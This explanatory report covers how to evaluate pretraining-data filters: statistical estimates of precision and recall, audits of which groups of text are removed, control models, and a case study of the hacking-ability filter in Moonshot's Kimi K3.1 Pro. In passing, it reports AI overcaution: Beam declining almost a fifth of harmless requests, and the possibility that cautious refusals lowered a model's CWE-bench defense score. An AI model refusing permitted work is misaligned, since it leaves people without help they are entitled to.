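Labeling errors can distort the estimate from the kept documents far more than the estimate from the removed ones. Suppose a coder, human or model, catches 90% of target documents and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Among the removed documents, the coder would flag 31.6%, close to the true 31.25%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Among the kept documents, the coder would flag 5.1% when the true rate is 0.1%. The developer would conclude that the filter had missed 49,000 target documents and had a recall of 16%, when its recall was actually 90%.

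The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for diseases measured with an imperfect test. If the coder flags a share *q* of the documents, has a recall of *r* and a false positive rate of *f*, then

true rate = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

For the kept documents, this gives (5.09% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or about 0.1%. But when the target is rare, the formula is sensitive to small errors in the coder's false positive rate. If the developer had estimated that rate at 4.9% instead of 5%, the formula would give about 2,100 missed documents. At 5.1%, it would give a negative number.

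For the kept documents, it is more reliable to have experts reread everything the first coder flagged, about 150 of a random 3,000. This removes the false positives, and dividing the number of confirmed cases by 0.9 accounts for those the coder missed.

The Rogan–Gladen formula also assumes that the coder makes errors as often on these documents as on the ones used to measure *r* and *f*. A newer method, *prediction-powered inference*, avoids that assumption. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for combining many labels from a model with a few from people. In its simplest form,

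estimate = model's rate on all documents + (people's rate − model's rate on a random sample)

Suppose a language model labels all 28,800 removed documents and flags 40% of them. People label a random 400 of these and flag 31.25%, while the model flags 41% of the same 400. The model's rate on the sample is 9.75 points higher than people's, so the corrected estimate for all the removed documents is 40 − 9.75, or 30.25%. If the model's labels differ from people's on 61 of the 400 documents, the margin of error is 3.7 points, compared with 4.5 using the human labels alone. People would have to label about 600 documents to get the same margin without the model.

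How much the method helps depends on how often the model agrees with people. It helps less with the kept documents, because a random sample of a few hundred will probably include none that the filter should have removed, and the model's errors can't be measured without them.

### Describing the removed text

To find where the filter made mistakes, the developer can group the removed documents by source, topic and dialect, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4, then divide the number removed from each group by the group's size before filtering. In the earlier example, where all 19,800 mistakes came from one field, someone reading 400 removed documents would quickly notice that field. They would also need to know that the field had 40,000 documents before filtering to see that the filter deleted about half of it.

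Because a high removal rate can be correct, the developer also needs the false positive rate for each group, which requires labeled documents from each one. A random sample often contains too few documents from some groups. Pages in African American English made up roughly 0.6% of those that C4's list removed, so a random sample of 400 removed pages would include about two.

Few developers publish anything like this. Stranisci and Hardmeier (AAAI 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports and identified eight ways of keeping harmful text out of English language models, ranging from using only trusted sources to following an unpublished safety policy. For ten models or model families, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and early versions of Claude, they found no method mentioned in the reports.

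The survey also found that developers had become less open. The first models it covered, such as BERT, were mostly trained on trusted sources with no filter for harm. A later group of developers, including C4's builders, published their filters and data. More recent reports tend to be vague. The report for Google's Gemma described its filtering in a short paragraph that named neither the rules nor the classifiers.

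Stranisci and Hardmeier separately tested seven filters on sentences that named real people, using five samples of about 103,000 web documents each. Of the five filters designed to catch harmful text, four removed mentions of Western women at the highest rate, and the fifth did the same for women from formerly colonized countries or minorities. Some differences between groups were tiny, especially for Perspective.

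The other two filters kept text that resembled a trusted source, and they removed a larger share of mentions of men than of women. The one modeled on Wikipedia removed 15% to 17% of mentions of men and 11% to 13% of mentions of women. The one modeled on web pages that Reddit users recommended removed 43% to 45% of mentions of men and about 33% of mentions of women. That filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the harm filters flagged, so flagged sentences became about a quarter more common in the remaining text.

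The harm filters also often flagged different sentences. Profanity-check, the classifier used for the Pile, flagged only 36% of the sentences flagged by the classifier used for Dolma. The most frequent matches for a list of hate terms included "married to" and "of white", which appear in many harmless sentences.

These removal rates don't show how often the filters were wrong, because nobody labeled the sentences as harmful or harmless. The test also covered only people listed in Wikidata, a public database with far more entries for Westerners and men. It provides little evidence about how the filters treat text by or about people who aren't well known.

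### Comparing trained models

The filtered model needs a control model trained on the same data with an equal amount of text removed at random, as in Rosser and Lee's experiments on OLMo. The amount should be measured in tokens. C4's word list removed 7.6% of pages but 21% of tokens, while removing a random 7.6% of pages would have removed only about 7.6% of tokens.

A second control is to remove random documents from the same sources and subjects as those the filter removed. If removing an equally large random sample of biology papers does the same damage as a biology filter, the damage probably comes from a general shortage of biology papers. The developer could then add harmless ones, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Training two or three models with different random removals also shows how much scores vary by chance.

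The developer should then test the model's general abilities and, separately, the skills closest to the unwanted behavior. For a virology filter, that means answering questions a doctor or vaccine researcher would ask. For a toxicity filter, it means recognizing and responding to insults, and for a flattery filter, agreeing with users who are right.

The evaluation should also test directly for the behavior or knowledge the filter was meant to remove. For a propensity, the test should include prompts unlike those in the training data, and it is worth repeating after a little harmless fine-tuning, because some behaviors then return. For dangerous knowledge, written answers or practical tasks are harder to get right by guessing than multiple-choice questions.

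Finally, the developer should decide in advance how large a loss would be unacceptable and check whether the results rule it out. Suppose the filtered model scores one point lower than the control on a biology test, with a standard error of 1.8 points. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 2.5 points to a loss of 4.5. If a loss of three points would be unacceptable, the test hasn't shown that the filter is safe to use.

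### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

We can apply these checks to Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026. The company had tried to remove some hacking ability from the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas.

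Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarizes Moonshot's account of the filter. The company noticed that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as later training grew. It traced the improvement to security material in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed security-related data from both and kept the general coding tasks.

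Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that K3 solved 33.3% and a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, solved 85.7%.

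The comparison with the unfiltered version is the most useful part, because few companies publish one. It shows that the removal had a modest effect, erasing about a sixth of the unfiltered version's gain over K3 (9.5 of 57 points). Counting the best of three attempts may make the effect look smaller than it is. If all tasks were equally hard, the two scores would correspond to success on 54% and 43% of single attempts.

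The effect is also very uncertain if the test was small, which seems likely from the scores. All four match a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 solved, though 42, 63 or some other number of tasks could also fit. If there were 21, the filter's whole measured effect is a difference of two tasks, which could easily be chance. Moonshot would have needed about 210 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 90.5% to 81%, assuming independent results for the two versions.

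Even after the removal, K3.1 Pro scored 48 points higher than K3. This may be because general coding practice also teaches hacking, or because the filter missed much of the security material. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for cybersecurity, gives some support to the second explanation. In its comparisons of related models, extra training on coding sometimes improved results in hacking contests and sometimes made them much worse, depending on whether the data taught the necessary security reasoning. Moonshot could help settle the question by sampling the data it kept to estimate the filter's recall.

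K3's original pretraining may be a third source. Since K3.1 Pro starts from K3, removing data from later training can't undo what K3 already learned. *Feyospace-v1* also reports that K3 scored 82.9% on CyberGym, where a model has to write an input that triggers a known flaw. Moonshot's test measures the further step of turning a flaw into a working attack.

Moonshot's stated aim was relative to other models. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". In Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro scored above DeepSeek's open model before the removal and below it afterward, but the test had 21 tasks, so each gap would be a single task.

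### Whether the filter weakened defense

Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, for instance by letting more organizations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. But defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, because they have to find a flaw before they can repair it and often confirm it by writing an attack. The comparison Maier describes covers only attacks, so it doesn't measure how much defensive skill the filter removed.

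A separate test measures defense directly. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, gave 11 models 250 real programs into which the researchers had inserted flaws. The instructions described each program and the attackers it might face, but not the flaws or their number. A repair counted only if it blocked the researchers' attacks and left the program working. K3.1 Pro succeeded in 45.3% of its attempts, the second-lowest score, although it does very well on a general coding test:

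| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (general coding) | CWE-bench (finding and repairing flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65.7% | 45.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% | 64.2% |

A filter that damaged defensive skill would produce this pattern, but other explanations are just as plausible. Maier notes that Moonshot ran its model mostly inside Claude Code, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands, while CWE-bench used a different program, OpenCode. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 57.6% in OpenCode, so OpenCode doesn't hold every model back. But Mistral Large 4, Qwen 3.8 Max and GLM 5.3 scored between 42% and 46%, so K3.1 Pro's result isn't unusual. CWE-bench also counts a refusal as a failure, so a cautious model could lose points on tasks it has the skill to complete.

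Only a test of the unfiltered version could separate these explanations, and CWE-bench didn't have one. Moonshot could run it on the 100 published tasks. With all 250 tasks, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' results, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about nine points, which is close to the loss Moonshot reported for attacks.

### What developers disclose

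Maier found no information in Moonshot's announcement about the training data or the amount of computation. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how much text the filter removed or whether the two versions had the same amount of training. If the released version had less reinforcement learning, some of the 9.5 points may be unrelated to the hacking data. Training a version with the same number of tasks removed at random would rule that out.

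The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes an open-weight model from the American company Reflection AI. It mentions what the company removed before pretraining, and has separate sections on biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking, and on tests by outside firms. On average, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures are useful to anyone deciding whether to use Beam, and the second shows a drawback, since the model failed to comply with almost a fifth of harmless requests. But they describe the model after all of its training, so we can't tell from them what effect the pretraining filter had.

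Moonshot compared filtered and unfiltered versions but gave little detail about the data, while Chen and colleagues at Anthropic described their classifiers and comparison but not the amount removed. O'Brien and colleagues came closest to a full disclosure, though they didn't measure their filters' precision or recall on real pretraining data. To judge the filter in a commercial model, an outsider would need:

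- the codebook that defines the target, with the agreement between coders who used it;
- the number of documents and tokens removed at each stage of training, by source and subject;
- random samples of the removed documents, and of the kept documents at different classifier scores;
- the estimated precision and recall, with confidence intervals and the number of documents read;
- scores for the filtered model and its controls on the same tests, including the skills closest to the target, with the number of questions and training runs.

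A developer can't safely publish every document the filter removed, because some are dangerous. It could publish many of the false positives once experts have checked them, and these show what harmless material the model lost.

Government testers could examine the rest in private. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test of K3 from July, when Moonshot was preparing to release the model's weights. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. If Moonshot gave UK AISI and CAISI both versions of K3.1 Pro, they could measure the filter's effect on attack and defense without relying on the company's own test.
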